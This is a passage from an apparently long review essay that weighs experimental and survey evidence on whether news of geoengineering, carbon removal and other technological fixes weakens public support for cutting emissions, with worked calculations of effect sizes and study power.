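| Geoengineering as a distraction | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% | 3.07% | 3.56% | 2.86% |

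Mentioning either technology cut sign-ups among liberals and moderates by 36 to 57 percent, and all four drops are statistically significant. Merk and Wagner write that these adverts crowded out engagement with climate action, although they stress in the title and abstract how little effect they found. Adverts with nearly the same wording produced no such drop when they asked people to like a page. Moderates liked the page more often after seeing the advert about geoengineering.

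Signing up takes longer than liking and is private, whereas friends can see a like. Perhaps people were less willing to make the effort but still wanted to be seen supporting the cause. Alternatively, some users may have lost interest before they reached the request, because the adverts that mentioned a fix were longer and warned about something most people had never heard of. An equally long advert about an unrelated distraction would have tested this.

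### What a click can measure

Clicking on an advert is a real act, but its meaning depends on what the advert offers. Merk and Wagner ran two further adverts in 2019, which presented removal or geoengineering as a way to limit climate change without cutting emissions and asked people to support the organisation's work exploring it. Users who signed up may want fewer emission cuts or may just like the organisation, while those who ignored the advert may object to geoengineering or may not have read it.

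Merk and Wagner interpret clicks in opposite ways within the same paper. For the adverts about sensible and rational policy, they would have counted extra likes for geoengineering as crowding out, because people would be drawn to the fix. In the newsletter experiment, they counted fewer sign-ups as crowding out, because people had turned away from climate action. Each reading is defensible for its own advert, but if both a rise and a fall can count as evidence of crowding out, clicks alone don't measure it.

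Another difficulty is that Facebook's software influences who sees an advert. Merk and Wagner tried to limit this, for example by setting separate budgets for different ages, genders and political leanings, but within those groups the software could still have shown different adverts to different kinds of people. The experiment also provides no information about the roughly 98 in 100 people who saw an advert and did nothing, some of whom may have changed their minds about climate policy.

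Merk and Wagner accept that their study most directly tests what people do on Facebook. The study is good evidence that a brief, sober mention of geoengineering doesn't greatly change how many people like an environmental group's page. To measure willingness to cut emissions, researchers could ask a random sample of the people who saw each advert, including those who never clicked, about a carbon tax a few days later.

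### Games in which everyone can lose

Donations and clicks are individual decisions, but whether a country cuts its emissions depends partly on what it expects other countries to do. Economists study such situations with collective-risk games, which Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, call disaster games. The basic version has four steps:

1. Each player receives some money.
2. Without consulting the others, each decides how much to pay into a common fund.
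3. If the fund reaches a known target, everyone keeps the money they have left.
4. If the fund falls short, a simulated disaster takes what they have left. Payments into the fund are gone either way.

Every player gains from prevention but would prefer the others to pay for it. Suppose four players have 100 tokens each and the target is 160. If each pays 40, they all keep 60. If one player pays nothing and the other three cover the full 160, she keeps all 100. But if the other three pay only 40 each, the fund stops at 120 and all four end up with nothing.

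In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry and colleagues used a version with no target, in which each investment reduced everyone's losses a little. The 120 American students played 15 rounds in groups of three that changed every round. Each player had 100 units per round, and earnings, which averaged about 21 dollars, depended on two randomly chosen rounds. The group would do best if everyone invested everything, but a purely selfish player would invest nothing.

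For 57 of the students, the rules changed after the fifth round. If the group had not prevented all the damage, its members could use solar geoengineering for free to reduce what remained. It could not remove the losses completely. Players differed in how much cooling suited them, and they lost money if they got too much or too little. The highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group, much as one country could cool the planet for everybody.

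In the first five rounds, both sets of students invested about 48 units. Over the next ten, average investment dropped to 32.6 among those without the cooling option and to 41.0 among those who had it (p = 0.029). The option therefore slowed the decline that is usual in such games. Players who had it had a good reason to keep investing in prevention, because more prevention reduced the need for cooling, and the person who wanted the most cooling tended to impose it on everyone. The average level of cooling was 25 percent higher than was best for the group.

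The experiment had only four sessions of each kind, and students in the same session kept meeting one another, so the 1,800 decisions amount to far fewer independent observations. The students with the option also had something new to think about in round six, while the others carried on as before. A fresh start alone can revive cooperation for a while, and the experiment had no comparison group that took a break or received an unrelated new rule.

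### How safe the fix is

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) varied the risk of the technology in a follow-up, *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*. They put 104 people into groups of four with 200 tokens per group, divided equally in some rounds and unequally in others. Each token in the common fund protected 1 percent of what every player had left, so 100 tokens protected everything. In half the sessions, if a group fell short of 100, any one member could use the technology for the whole group. If it worked, everyone kept their remaining tokens, and if it failed, everyone lost them. The players knew the odds before they contributed to the fund.

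| Chance that the fix works | Average paid in by a group | Groups that reached 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No fix available | 77.9 | 8% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% |

Players paid more when the fix was dangerous, presumably because a single reckless member could ruin the group. About 15 percent of players used a fix with a 50 percent chance of working, and a few used one that would probably fail. When the fix was 90 percent safe, players paid less than with no fix. That drop was not statistically significant, but only 36 group decisions involved the safe fix, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop.

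Paying less would have been sensible in that case. Suppose each player starts with 50 tokens. If all of them pay 25, they are fully protected and keep 25. If nobody pays and they rely on the safe fix, each can expect

0.9 × 50 = 45 tokens.

With even odds, the expected amount is 25, the same as from full cooperation but with much more risk. A player who relies on the safe fix is therefore not being complacent. The game can't test whether people overrate a risky fix, because players know the exact odds.

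### Leaders who expect the public to slacken

Andrews, Delton and Kline added a policymaker to the game in an experiment first published as *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022) and described again in their book. Each group had five members, recruited online. Four were citizens, who had 100 tokens each (worth a cent apiece) and faced the target of 160. The fifth was the policymaker, who had 60 tokens and would also lose everything in a disaster but could not pay into the fund.

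The policymaker decided whether to use geoengineering, which was free. If it worked, it solved the whole problem, and if it failed, the group was no worse off. The policymaker knew its chance of success, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. When the citizens decided what to pay, they knew these five possibilities and whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, but not the actual chance or the outcome.

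The researchers set the payoffs so that citizens would do best to pay anyway. If each pays 40 tokens, each keeps 60 for certain. If nobody pays and geoengineering has a 50 percent chance of working, the average of the five possible chances, each can expect only 50. The advantage of paying shrinks if policymakers use the technology mainly when it is likely to work, since citizens could then take its use as a sign that it would probably work.

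Citizens paid the same whether or not the policymaker had used geoengineering. In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues didn't tell some citizens the possible odds, so they could imagine that the technology was almost certain to succeed. Another group had no policymaker and never heard of geoengineering. Citizens paid around 50 tokens on average in every condition, more than the 40 each needed to pay. Payments were very slightly lower when the instructions mentioned geoengineering, but the researchers think the difference is too small to mean much.

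The policymakers behaved as if they expected citizens to stop paying once they heard of a fix. When geoengineering had a 90 percent chance of success, 99 percent of policymakers used it, but when it had a 10 percent chance, only 39 percent did. Andrews and colleagues call this "moral hazard anticipation". A policymaker who expects citizens to stop paying should withhold a fix that will probably fail, because the group will still need their money. But the citizens would have gone on paying, and geoengineering was free and harmless, so withholding it only deprived the group of a chance of rescue.

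The choices fit this explanation, but there is a simpler one. Some players may have seen no point in using a technology that fails nine times in ten, even for free. A version in which citizens never learn what the policymaker decided would distinguish between the two explanations. If policymakers held back because they feared slackening, they would no longer have a reason to, and the 39 percent should rise towards 99.

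Outside the laboratory, many people expect others to make less effort, as Corner and Pidgeon found among Britons who valued the welfare of others. This expectation has some basis, since Merk and Wagner mention a 2019 survey in which laypeople's stated preferences showed moral hazard, though experts' did not. But if officials overestimate the effect, they may refuse to fund research on a useful technology, or to discuss it publicly, for fear of a public reaction that would not happen.

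### What the games leave out

The games are simple enough for researchers to calculate the best move, but that simplicity removes much of what people worry about. Players read exactly what the fix can do, usually with the odds, and nobody exaggerates its benefits to them. No oil company advertises the fix, and no political party includes it in its programme. The "policymakers" were online workers who had no voters to please or opinion polls to consult.

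The groups were also small. In a group of four, everyone knows that one person who stops paying can bring on the disaster. A citizen among 300 million can't make that difference, so a promised fix may give her an excuse that the players didn't have. The games also lasted about an hour or less, while decisions on emissions stretch over decades and much of the damage falls on people who have no part in those decisions.

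## Why news of a fix can raise support for prevention

Two of the experiments reported that solar geoengineering made people do more about the climate: the American vote on a carbon tax and the German sale of carbon offsets. Both reports depend on adjusting for answers that people gave after reading the text, so a rise in support for emission cuts is not well established. But some studies found that people became more worried, and an upward push could be hiding in the null results by cancelling out reassurance. Whether the same push would occur with another technology depends on its cause. There are at least four possibilities:

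- People take the fix as a sign that experts are frightened. They should then see the danger as greater and want more of everything that might reduce it, possibly including the fix.
- People want to avoid ever having to use the fix. Their view of the danger need not change, but the riskier the fix sounds, the more they should favour emission cuts.
- The fix makes the problem easier to admit for people who dislike regulation, because admitting it no longer commits them to new taxes and rules. Acceptance of the science should rise among these people and much less among others.
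- The message annoys people because it seems to excuse inaction, and they push back. Psychologists call this reactance. Any rise should come with anger, and be largest when the message pushes hardest.

### Making the problem easier to admit

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies "cultural cognition", people's tendency to accept or dismiss evidence of danger according to their group's values. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on how much warming she will live through, but she can lose her friends' support by disagreeing with them about it. People who prize free enterprise and established authority may hear climate science as an accusation against industry. To them, geoengineering is a more welcome story, in which human ingenuity overcomes a natural limit.

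In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this idea on 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England. The polling firm YouGov ran the experiment in the summer of 2011, and the researchers dropped 171 people who finished in under six minutes, leaving 2,829. Their working paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, describes the experiment in detail.

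Everyone read an extract from an invented journal article, pieced together from two real ones. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so that even strict limits on emissions would not prevent flooded coasts and severe droughts. Before that, each person read one of three newspaper stories:

- The control story was about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights.
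- In the emission limits story, an invented scientific society responded to the article by demanding a stricter ceiling on carbon dioxide. The pictures showed smokestacks and a "save the climate" banner.
- In the geoengineering story, the same society called for investment in geoengineering instead of stricter limits. The pictures showed machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air and a vessel that sprays clouds to make them reflect more sunlight.

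Participants then judged how convincing the journal article was, whether its authors were biased, whether such computer models are unreliable, and whether policymakers should wait for more studies. They also answered four questions about whether the planet is warming, whether humans are the cause, whether inaction will have bad consequences, and how great the risk is. The researchers combined each set of answers into a scale measured in SD. They also used twelve statements to place participants on the two worldview scales that the carbon tax study later used.

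The table shows how much the two cultural groups differed in judging the article. It compares a person one standard deviation towards the hierarchical and individualist ends of the scales with a person equally far towards the egalitarian and communitarian ends. The gaps are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Story read first | United States | England | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
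| Traffic lights | 2.06 SD | 0.80 SD | 1.40 SD |
| Emission limits | 2.46 SD | 0.90 SD | 1.72 SD |
| Geoengineering | 1.88 SD | 0.50 SD | 1.20 SD |

The gap was about half an SD smaller after the geoengineering story than after the emission limits story, a statistically clear difference. It was only 0.2 SD smaller than after the traffic lights story, and Kahan and colleagues call the polarization in those two groups comparable. The call for strict limits could therefore equally be said to have increased polarization. The researchers reply that real life has no control group, because people always hear about climate science alongside proposals for what to do. That's a fair reason to compare the two proposals, but people in real life would also hear both, and no participant in the experiment did.

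Hierarchical individualists found the article sounder after the geoengineering story than after the emission limits story, by 0.17 SD, while egalitarian communitarians found it less sound, by 0.20 SD, so average acceptance hardly changed. Kahan mentioned only the first shift when he described the study for general readers in Good Authority's *You can change the minds of climate change skeptics. Here's how* (2015). The second matters for precaution because the people who usually favour emission cuts most had become less convinced by the evidence for them.

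Concern about climate change was 0.13 SD higher among people who read the geoengineering story than among those who read about traffic lights, with a confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.22. This is good evidence against the idea that the story made people complacent, but it doesn't fit the explanation the study set out to test. If the fix had made the problem easier to admit, concern should have risen mostly among hierarchical individualists, but the gap in concern between the two camps was 1.66 SD after either story, so concern rose about equally in both.

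An even rise in concern fits the alarm explanation better, but it could also have occurred simply because readers were impressed that a second group of scientists had accepted the article's findings. The emission limits story included the same endorsement, and its readers' concern fell between that of the other two groups, without differing significantly from either. Kahan wrote in Good Authority that the geoengineering readers were the most concerned. That is true of the averages, but the experiment can't show that geoengineering raised concern more than a call for emission limits did.

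The study also didn't measure support for emission cuts. Somebody can accept that warming is dangerous and want geoengineering instead of a carbon tax, and the story encouraged that preference. Skuce's critique, *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (2015), points out that the story called limiting emissions "a wasteful and futile strategy" and said geoengineering would spare consumers and businesses the cost of regulation. Yet the study's abstract describes geoengineering as a supplement to emission limits. Skuce suspects that hierarchical individualists would have been less keen on geoengineering had they known that in practice it would need carbon prices and international control.

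Skuce also objected that the error bars overlap, but this is a weaker point because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The carbon dioxide target in the emission limits story was 175 parts per million, presumably a misprint. Skuce notes that this concentration would bring back the last ice age. Any readers who noticed had a good reason, unrelated to their values, to be dismissive.

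This explanation predicts that reading about geoengineering will make conservatives less sceptical that humans are changing the climate, but a later American study, *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019), did not find this effect. Raimi and colleagues describe their result as contrary to previous research, but the conflict is smaller than that suggests. Kahan's team found that geoengineering clearly narrowed the divide between the camps only in their opinions of one unfamiliar article, and only in comparison with a call for strict limits. Most Americans decided long ago whether humans cause global warming, so a single text is less likely to change their minds about that.

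The other surveys are inconclusive. In the 2024 experiment, support for emission cuts rose somewhat among people who had been unconcerned about warming, as this explanation predicts. In the carbon tax vote, however, the apparent rise came from egalitarians and communitarians. The British conservatives who came to trust climate scientists more after reading about geoengineering were no more willing to pay. Hearing about a fix may make it easier for some people to accept evidence of a danger, but the surveys provide little evidence that they then want more precaution.

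### Pushing back against the message

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the theory of reactance in 1966. It holds that when something threatens or removes a freedom people believe they have, they become motivated to restore it. A shopper who feels pressured to buy one brand may choose another to show that the choice is hers. She may also decide that the brand is bad or the salesman dishonest.

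Brehm thought that researchers could not measure reactance directly and had to infer it from its effects, according to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*. But people can act against a message for many reasons, so later researchers began to ask about the feeling itself. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used a widely used set of questions. People first say whether the message threatened their freedom to choose, tried to make a decision for them, or tried to manipulate or pressure them. They then rate how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry they feel, and how negative their thoughts were. Other studies look for counter-arguments more directly. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, for example, participants typed what they had thought while looking at campaign images, and the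 researchers picked out the critical thoughts.

It isn't obvious why news of a technological fix would provoke reactance, since it forbids nothing and if anything leaves people freer to do as they like. They would have to feel that somebody was trying to talk them out of precaution. Demands for precaution are a more natural trigger. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* describes 2026 research by Bilfinger and colleagues, who found that appeals to change one's own behaviour seem more threatening to autonomy than messages about policy, and lead to anger and counter-arguments. Hierarchical individualists may have reacted similarly when they read that scientists wanted stricter limits. If so, geoengineering made the evidence seem more acceptable partly because the story about it left out an irritating demand.

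No published experiment on a promised fix seems to have included these questions. The closest case involving technology is *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats that change people's settings. Participants reported more anger and negative thoughts when the reason for a change was not transparent. But a thermostat that resets itself takes away people's control over the temperature in their own homes, and a plan to cool the planet does not take away control in a comparable way.

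Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook experiments with Christine Merk, said in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that extreme messages can produce moral hazard "or its inverse". The inverse, a rise in support, might be reactance, but clicks on an advert can't show whether people felt pressured or angry. Studies in this literature haven't asked them, and alarm would explain the rise equally well.

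### Trees, machines and particles

People are alarmed by a fix, or want to avoid it, only if they find it unpleasant, and they find some technologies much more unpleasant than others. One reason is that they dislike tampering with nature. *Exploring cross-national public support for the use of enhanced weathering* summarises earlier studies in which people described climate engineering as messing with natural processes while leaving the main cause of warming untouched. Among methods of carbon removal, they preferred planting trees to direct air capture or bioenergy with carbon capture, both of which seemed more like tampering.

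Gonzalez-Coffin, Attari and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalness catalyzes public support for carbon dioxide removal and low-carbon energy technologies*, asked Americans about six ways of removing carbon and four sources of low-carbon energy. The more natural a technology seemed to people, the more they supported it and the less risky and frightening they found it. Nautilus' *How our attraction to natural fixes can stymie climate progress* reports that perceived naturalness was more closely associated with support than perceived risks, benefits, fear or familiarity were.

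These are correlations, and people who like a technology for other reasons may come to call it natural. A second study therefore varied how direct air capture was described. According to the University of Michigan's *Clearing the air* (2026), some participants read that it absorbs carbon dioxide much as leaves do, while others read about an industrial process with synthetic filters. The comparison with leaves made the technology seem safer, more beneficial and more acceptable. Political beliefs also predicted support for the technologies, but were largely unrelated to how much people cared about naturalness.

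This research did not cover solar geoengineering, but spraying acid droplets into the stratosphere presumably seems less natural than any method it covered. Trees are familiar, and *Carbon removal beyond the trees* calls them "archetypal symbols of nature". If unnaturalness is what alarms people, news of particles should alarm them enough to partly offset the reassurance it gives, while news of tree planting should only reassure them. Tree planting would then reduce support for emission cuts more than particles would.

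A dislike of tampering with nature helps explain which fixes people want, but it can't by itself explain which ones reduce their support for prevention. In the best available comparison between removal methods, *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017), direct air capture and bioenergy with carbon capture made climate change seem less threatening, but reforestation did not. Yet people most often object to direct air capture because it seems unnatural, according to the review *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews*.

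How powerful a technology seems probably also matters, which was one of the two explanations EPIC offered for the reforestation result. Machines that filter the air may seem powerful and only mildly unpleasant, which would make them the most reassuring. Particles may seem powerful but very unpleasant, so the two reactions could roughly cancel out. This would fit the results so far, but it is a guess made after seeing them. To test it, researchers could vary both how natural a technology sounds and how much warming it would prevent.

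### Telling the explanations apart

Asking people how threatened or angry they feel would help, but as with other indirect effects, their answers would be weak evidence of what caused a change in support. Varying the text they read is more informative, because each explanation implies that a different edit to the text should eliminate the rise in support.

Alarm and avoidance are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a more dangerous fix both suggests a more desperate situation and gives people more reason to avoid it. Researchers could tell half the readers that deep emission cuts would make the fix unnecessary, and the other half that governments will need it whatever happens to emissions. If people support cuts in order to avoid the fix, support should rise only in the first group. If they are alarmed, it should rise in both, perhaps more in the second. The disaster text in the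 2019 experiment lowered support for cuts, which is evidence against a simple version of avoidance. The game in which players paid more when the fix was risky supports avoidance, though those players knew that paying enough would make the fix unnecessary.

To test whether a fix makes the problem easier to admit, researchers could present it either as a replacement for a carbon tax or as something the tax would fund. People who dislike regulation should accept the science more readily only when the fix replaces the tax. Researchers would have to measure that dislike before anyone reads the text. Neither alarm nor a dislike of tampering with nature should depend on which version people read. Dislike of tampering also seems to be about as common on the left as on the right, so an equally large rise in support for prevention in both parties would favour alarm or avoidance as the explanation.

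Researchers can test for reactance by adding a sentence that removes the pressure, such as a reminder that readers are free to make up their own minds. If readers were resisting pressure, the reminder should reduce both their anger and their extra support for emission cuts. If the news had frightened them, the reminder should make no difference.

These tests need large samples because each compares the effect of mentioning the fix between two versions of a text. With *n* people in each of four groups (either version, with or without the fix), the standard error of the difference between the two effects is 2/√*n* SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, a study needs about 3,100 people per group, or 12,500 in all. Asking about ideology and concern beforehand, as the 2024 experiment did, could reduce the total to roughly 4,200.

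## Faith in technology and delay outside experiments

Experiments have found little sign that reading a short text about a technological fix lowers support for precaution. Evidence from outside experiments looks more worrying. People who trust technology to solve climate change are less willing to pay for climate action, and governments have for decades planned around technologies that came late or not at all. But nobody randomly assigned people to trust technology or governments to hear particular promises, so something else may have caused the inaction.

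### Dutch techno-optimists and 1 percent of income

The largest estimate comes from *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change*, a preprint that draws on a survey of 23,395 people in the Netherlands. Techno-optimism here means the belief that technological innovation alone is enough to deal with climate change. The researchers estimate that this belief makes people 18.7 percent less likely to be willing to give 1 percent of their monthly household income to address the problem (95 percent interval 15.6 to 20.7). The effect was much smaller among people on the political right, few of whom were willing to pay anyway.

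The abstract leaves unclear whether 18.7 percent is a proportional fall or a fall in percentage points. If 60 percent of comparable people without the belief would pay, a fall of 18.7 points would leave 41 percent of techno-optimists willing to pay, while a proportional fall would leave 49 percent. Percentage points seem more likely, because causal analyses of yes-or-no answers usually report the difference between two probabilities. The result for the right also fits this reading, because where only 15 percent are willing, willingness can't fall by 18.7 points, though it could fall by 18.7 percent of 15. The calculations below therefore use percentage points.

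The researchers used a structural causal model to isolate the effect of the belief. Such a model starts with a diagram of what the researcher thinks influences what, and the diagram determines which characteristics to hold constant. The abstract doesn't list these characteristics, but the separate result for the right shows that the researchers measured political orientation. Not measuring it would have been a serious omission, because *Underestimated Climate Action Support In the Netherlands* (Sachisthal, Dablander and Haslbeck, 2026) found that both willingness to contribute and beliefs about climate change varied with political affiliation among 25,026 Dutch voters.

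Resentment is another possible common cause. NL Times' *Dutch think climate policy spares major polluters, want to contribute less* (2026) reports that the share of Dutch people willing to act against climate change themselves fell from 71 to 64 percent in a year. The national institute behind the survey found that people often think citizens are paying while big polluters get off lightly. Someone who feels this way may refuse to pay and also prefer to leave the problem to engineers. If the diagram omits such an influence, the estimate can be wrong however large the sample, and the confidence interval won't show the error.

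The belief may also be a result of the unwillingness. A person who doesn't want to give up 1 percent of her income may find it comforting to think that technology will take care of things. Suppose that 600 people in 1,000 would pay and 400 wouldn't, and that a fifth of each group are techno-optimists, so the belief is unrelated to willingness. Then 60 of the people who wouldn't pay adopt the belief as an excuse:

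| | Would pay | Would not pay | Share who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-optimists | 120 | 140 | 46.2% |
| Everyone else | 480 | 260 | 64.9% |

The gap is 18.7 points, the same as the Dutch estimate, even though the belief hasn't changed anybody's willingness. Only 6 percent of the population had to use the belief as an excuse to produce a gap this large. Adjusting for age, income and politics wouldn't remove the gap, because people who are alike in all three can still differ in whether they want an excuse.

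Surveying the same people every year would help show whether techno-optimism makes people less willing to pay or is an excuse they adopt after becoming unwilling. If it makes them less willing, people who become techno-optimists one year should become less willing to pay by the next. Assigning the belief at random would be better, but the closest attempts, Meijers and Rutjens's experiments with praise for science, were too small to measure the effect well.

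It is also unclear how many people who say they are willing to pay would do so. Researchers have put nearly the same question to almost 130,000 people around the world. Christine Merk, who worked on the German carbon offset experiment, called the question very hypothetical, Clean Energy Wire reported.

### What techno-optimistic scientists do

Dablander, Lange and colleagues, in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, similarly object to a study of nearly 8,000 people that measured intentions but described them as action. Fabian Dablander also led a survey of scientists' civic engagement and lifestyles. *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*, a 2025 preprint, covers 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. It defines techno-optimists as those who expect technological progress to take care of most of the damage from climate change.

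A little more than a quarter of the scientists thought technology could solve the climate crisis, and 44 percent disagreed. The techno-optimists' civic engagement, such as signing petitions and joining protests, was 28 percent lower than that of their colleagues. They were also 20 percent less likely to have made major changes in their lives, such as flying less. Daily Baltic's *Tech-optimistic scientists are less likely to act on climate* (2026) gives these two figures as 23 and 18 percent in the version published in a journal in October 2026. If the data were the same, the change shows how much such estimates depend on choices in the analysis.

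These figures are proportions, and the differences look smaller in percentage points. *“Tech Optimism” Vs. Realistic Hope* (Ball, 2026), a commentary critical of such optimism, quotes the journal article's finding that each one-unit rise in techno-optimism lowers civic engagement by 3.2 percentage points on average. If answers ran from 1 to 5, the most and least optimistic scientists would differ by about 13 points.

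The same doubts about cause apply here. In posts about the preprint, Dablander (2025) described the regression models as "causally informed", so they too rest on assumptions about what influences what. Techno-optimism was highest in the applied sciences and lowest in the humanities, and a scientist's field may affect both belief and action. An engineer may believe in technology because she builds it, and stay away from protests because nobody in her department goes to them. Action can also change beliefs, since a scientist who joins a climate group will meet people who distrust technological fixes and may come to agree with them. Ignorance about climate change is a less likely explanation, since scientists who work on it were about as techno-optimistic as the rest.

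Personal action is also different from support for precaution, and the two might even conflict. Anderson (2026), in *Technological Optimism and the Unspoken Abandonment of Paris*, says his comments on the study drew criticism, including the question of whether prioritizing lifestyle changes over technology might weaken democratic support for climate action. He thinks the objection deserves serious consideration.

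Liking technology and relying on it alone may also have opposite effects. *Attitudes towards technology and their relationship with pro-environmental behaviour* (2024) reports three Swiss surveys of about 550 people each. It separates general optimism about technology from "techno-fix" attitudes, roughly the view that technology can replace changes in behaviour. People with techno-fix attitudes had weaker intentions to protect the environment. General optimism was associated with stronger intentions, through greater concern about climate change, and so was pessimism about technology. The Dutch definition of techno-optimism emphasises innovation alone, so it is closer to the Swiss techno-fix attitude than to general optimism. Enthusiasm about new technology may therefore do no harm as long as people don't conclude that nothing else is needed.

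### Technological promises in climate policy

Governments can rely on a future technology whatever the public thinks of it. McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, divide international climate policy into five periods. In each one, policymakers framed their targets differently and placed their hopes in a somewhat different set of technologies:

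| Climate summit | Form of the target | Prominent promises |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a set date | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture, then bioenergy with capture |
| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | A total budget of emissions | Carbon removal, mainly bioenergy with capture |
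| Paris, 2015 | A maximum rise in temperature | More carbon removal, including direct air capture |

Lancaster University's press release about the research, *Why relying on new technology won’t save the planet*, refers to forty years of delay. The five periods cover about thirty years, as does McLaren's (2020) summary for general readers, *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*.

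Many of the promises influenced policy through computer models that look for the cheapest way to meet a climate target. The models discount future costs, so a dollar spent decades from now counts for less than a dollar spent today. Suppose that removing a ton of carbon dioxide will cost 200 dollars in forty years, and that the discount rate is 5 percent a year. In today's terms, the removal costs

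200 / 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 28 dollars.

A model will select this plan over an emission cut that costs 50 dollars now because the plan looks cheaper. But it works only if somebody builds the machines, and if nobody does, the carbon dioxide will already be in the air.

Carbon capture had a similar history. Modellers used it to justify a slower move away from coal, and the promise that new power plants would be "capture-ready" made it easier to keep building them. The technology was still barely used when McLaren and Markusson wrote. They don't claim that anybody planned the delay, since scientists and modellers can make such promises in good faith and the delay may become visible only afterwards.

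Other research looks at the people who make the promises. *In tech we trust* (Fressoz, 2025) traces a bias towards technology in the IPCC's work on emission cuts. *There is new technology here that can perform miracles* examines Danish television debates in which politicians and lobbyists answered criticism of high-emission policies by expressing confidence in innovation. *The changing shape of climate technofixes* (Low, 2026) argues that many promoters of today's speculative technologies are also making the climate crisis worse. These studies show that people with an interest in delay use technological promises, but they don't show how many listeners those promises persuade.

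### What a history can show about cause

Researchers who disagree about whether carbon removal delays emission cuts often look for different things. They commonly find the effect in models, where future removal replaces earlier cuts. Outside the models, some look for changes in individual attitudes or behaviour, and tend to conclude that the risk is overstated. Others study governments, companies and the wider economy, and count a wider range of delaying practices as evidence. Studies of individuals can miss a ministry that postpones a coal phase-out because its model assumes carbon removal, while the broader studies risk counting every delay that coincided with a promise.

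A good history can establish that a promise came before a decision, that officials used it as a reason, and who gained, but not what officials would have decided without the promise. Before the Rio summit, President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed binding emission targets and, as Ball recounts, argued that research and markets would deal with the problem. But Bush also reportedly insisted that the American way of life was not up for negotiation, so he might well have rejected the targets even without the prospect of new technology.

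Delay can also lead to promises of technological fixes. In McLaren and Markusson's account, emissions kept rising until modellers had almost no way to meet the targets without assuming large-scale carbon removal later. They describe promises, models and policies as shaping one another, which is plausible but makes it hard to say how much delay the promises added. Their examples come mainly from Britain, and they acknowledge that promises, models and policies didn't change in step.

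Researchers could get stronger evidence by comparing decisions on similar coal plants proposed at about the same time, some in countries where being capture-ready helped to win a permit and some in countries where it didn't. If the promise mattered, regulators should have approved more plants in the first group. Policies in those countries may simply have favored coal more, so the researchers would also need to compare approval rates from before the promise existed.

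### One short text and years of promises

Even if the whole Dutch estimate is causal, experiments could still correctly find almost no effect, because a few paragraphs seldom change a general belief about technology. Suppose a text turns 5 readers in 100 into techno-optimists. Willingness to pay then falls by

0.05 × 18.7 ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

If about 60 percent of people are willing initially, that effect is about 0.02 SD, and an experiment would need more than 40,000 people per group to detect it reliably. If years of speeches and advertising persuaded 30 people in 100, willingness would fall by 5.6 points, enough to decide a close referendum. The geoengineering text in the 2024 experiment made people less confident that technology would solve global warming without emission cuts, so there was no reason to expect it to reduce support in this way.

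Small experiments miss much larger effects. With 200 people in each group and a standard error of 0.10 SD, an estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. A true effect of exactly that size would get there only half the time, because chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. For a four-in-five chance, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 = 0.28 SD.

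An effect of 0.28 SD is about 14 percentage points on the question about 1 percent of income. By the Dutch estimate, a text would have to turn nearly three quarters of its readers into techno-optimists to have an effect that large. If a quarter of the readers were techno-optimists already, it would have to persuade almost all the others.

The largest experiments don't have this problem, and they are good evidence that the texts they used had little effect. But their control groups had also lived through years of news about electric cars, carbon capture and fusion. The experiments therefore measure what one more text adds, which would be nothing if the earlier promises had already had their full effect.

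Repeated promises might also have a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects. People forget what they read, opponents dispute the promises, and those who have heard about carbon capture for twenty years may have stopped believing in it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive either a promise or unrelated science news every week for a year, then asking both groups whether they support emission cuts some months after the last message.

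Even that experiment would leave out the people who write the laws. Lobbyists bring their promises to ministers and officials, and few experiments have tested how officials respond, though Malhotra and colleagues did so with companies' voluntary pledges. A minister under pressure from industry can use the promise of carbon capture as a respectable reason to postpone a carbon tax, even if she doesn't believe it will work and voters haven't changed their minds.

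## Vaccine news, company pledges and other cheap substitutes

Solar geoengineering and large-scale carbon removal are unfamiliar to most people and years away, if they come at all. Experiments on more ordinary, nearer-term fixes have found clearer drops in support for precaution. Swedes who had just read about COVID-19 vaccines planned to be less careful, voluntary company programmes reduced demand for regulation, and a painless energy policy reduced support for a carbon tax.

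### Vaccines on the way

In December 2020, Britain began giving people COVID-19 vaccines while infections were still spreading fast and governments were asking everyone to keep their distance. Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested whether the vaccine news made people less careful in *Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance* (2021). The figures below come from their earlier working paper, *Anticipation of COVID-19 Vaccines Reduces Social Distancing* (2020).

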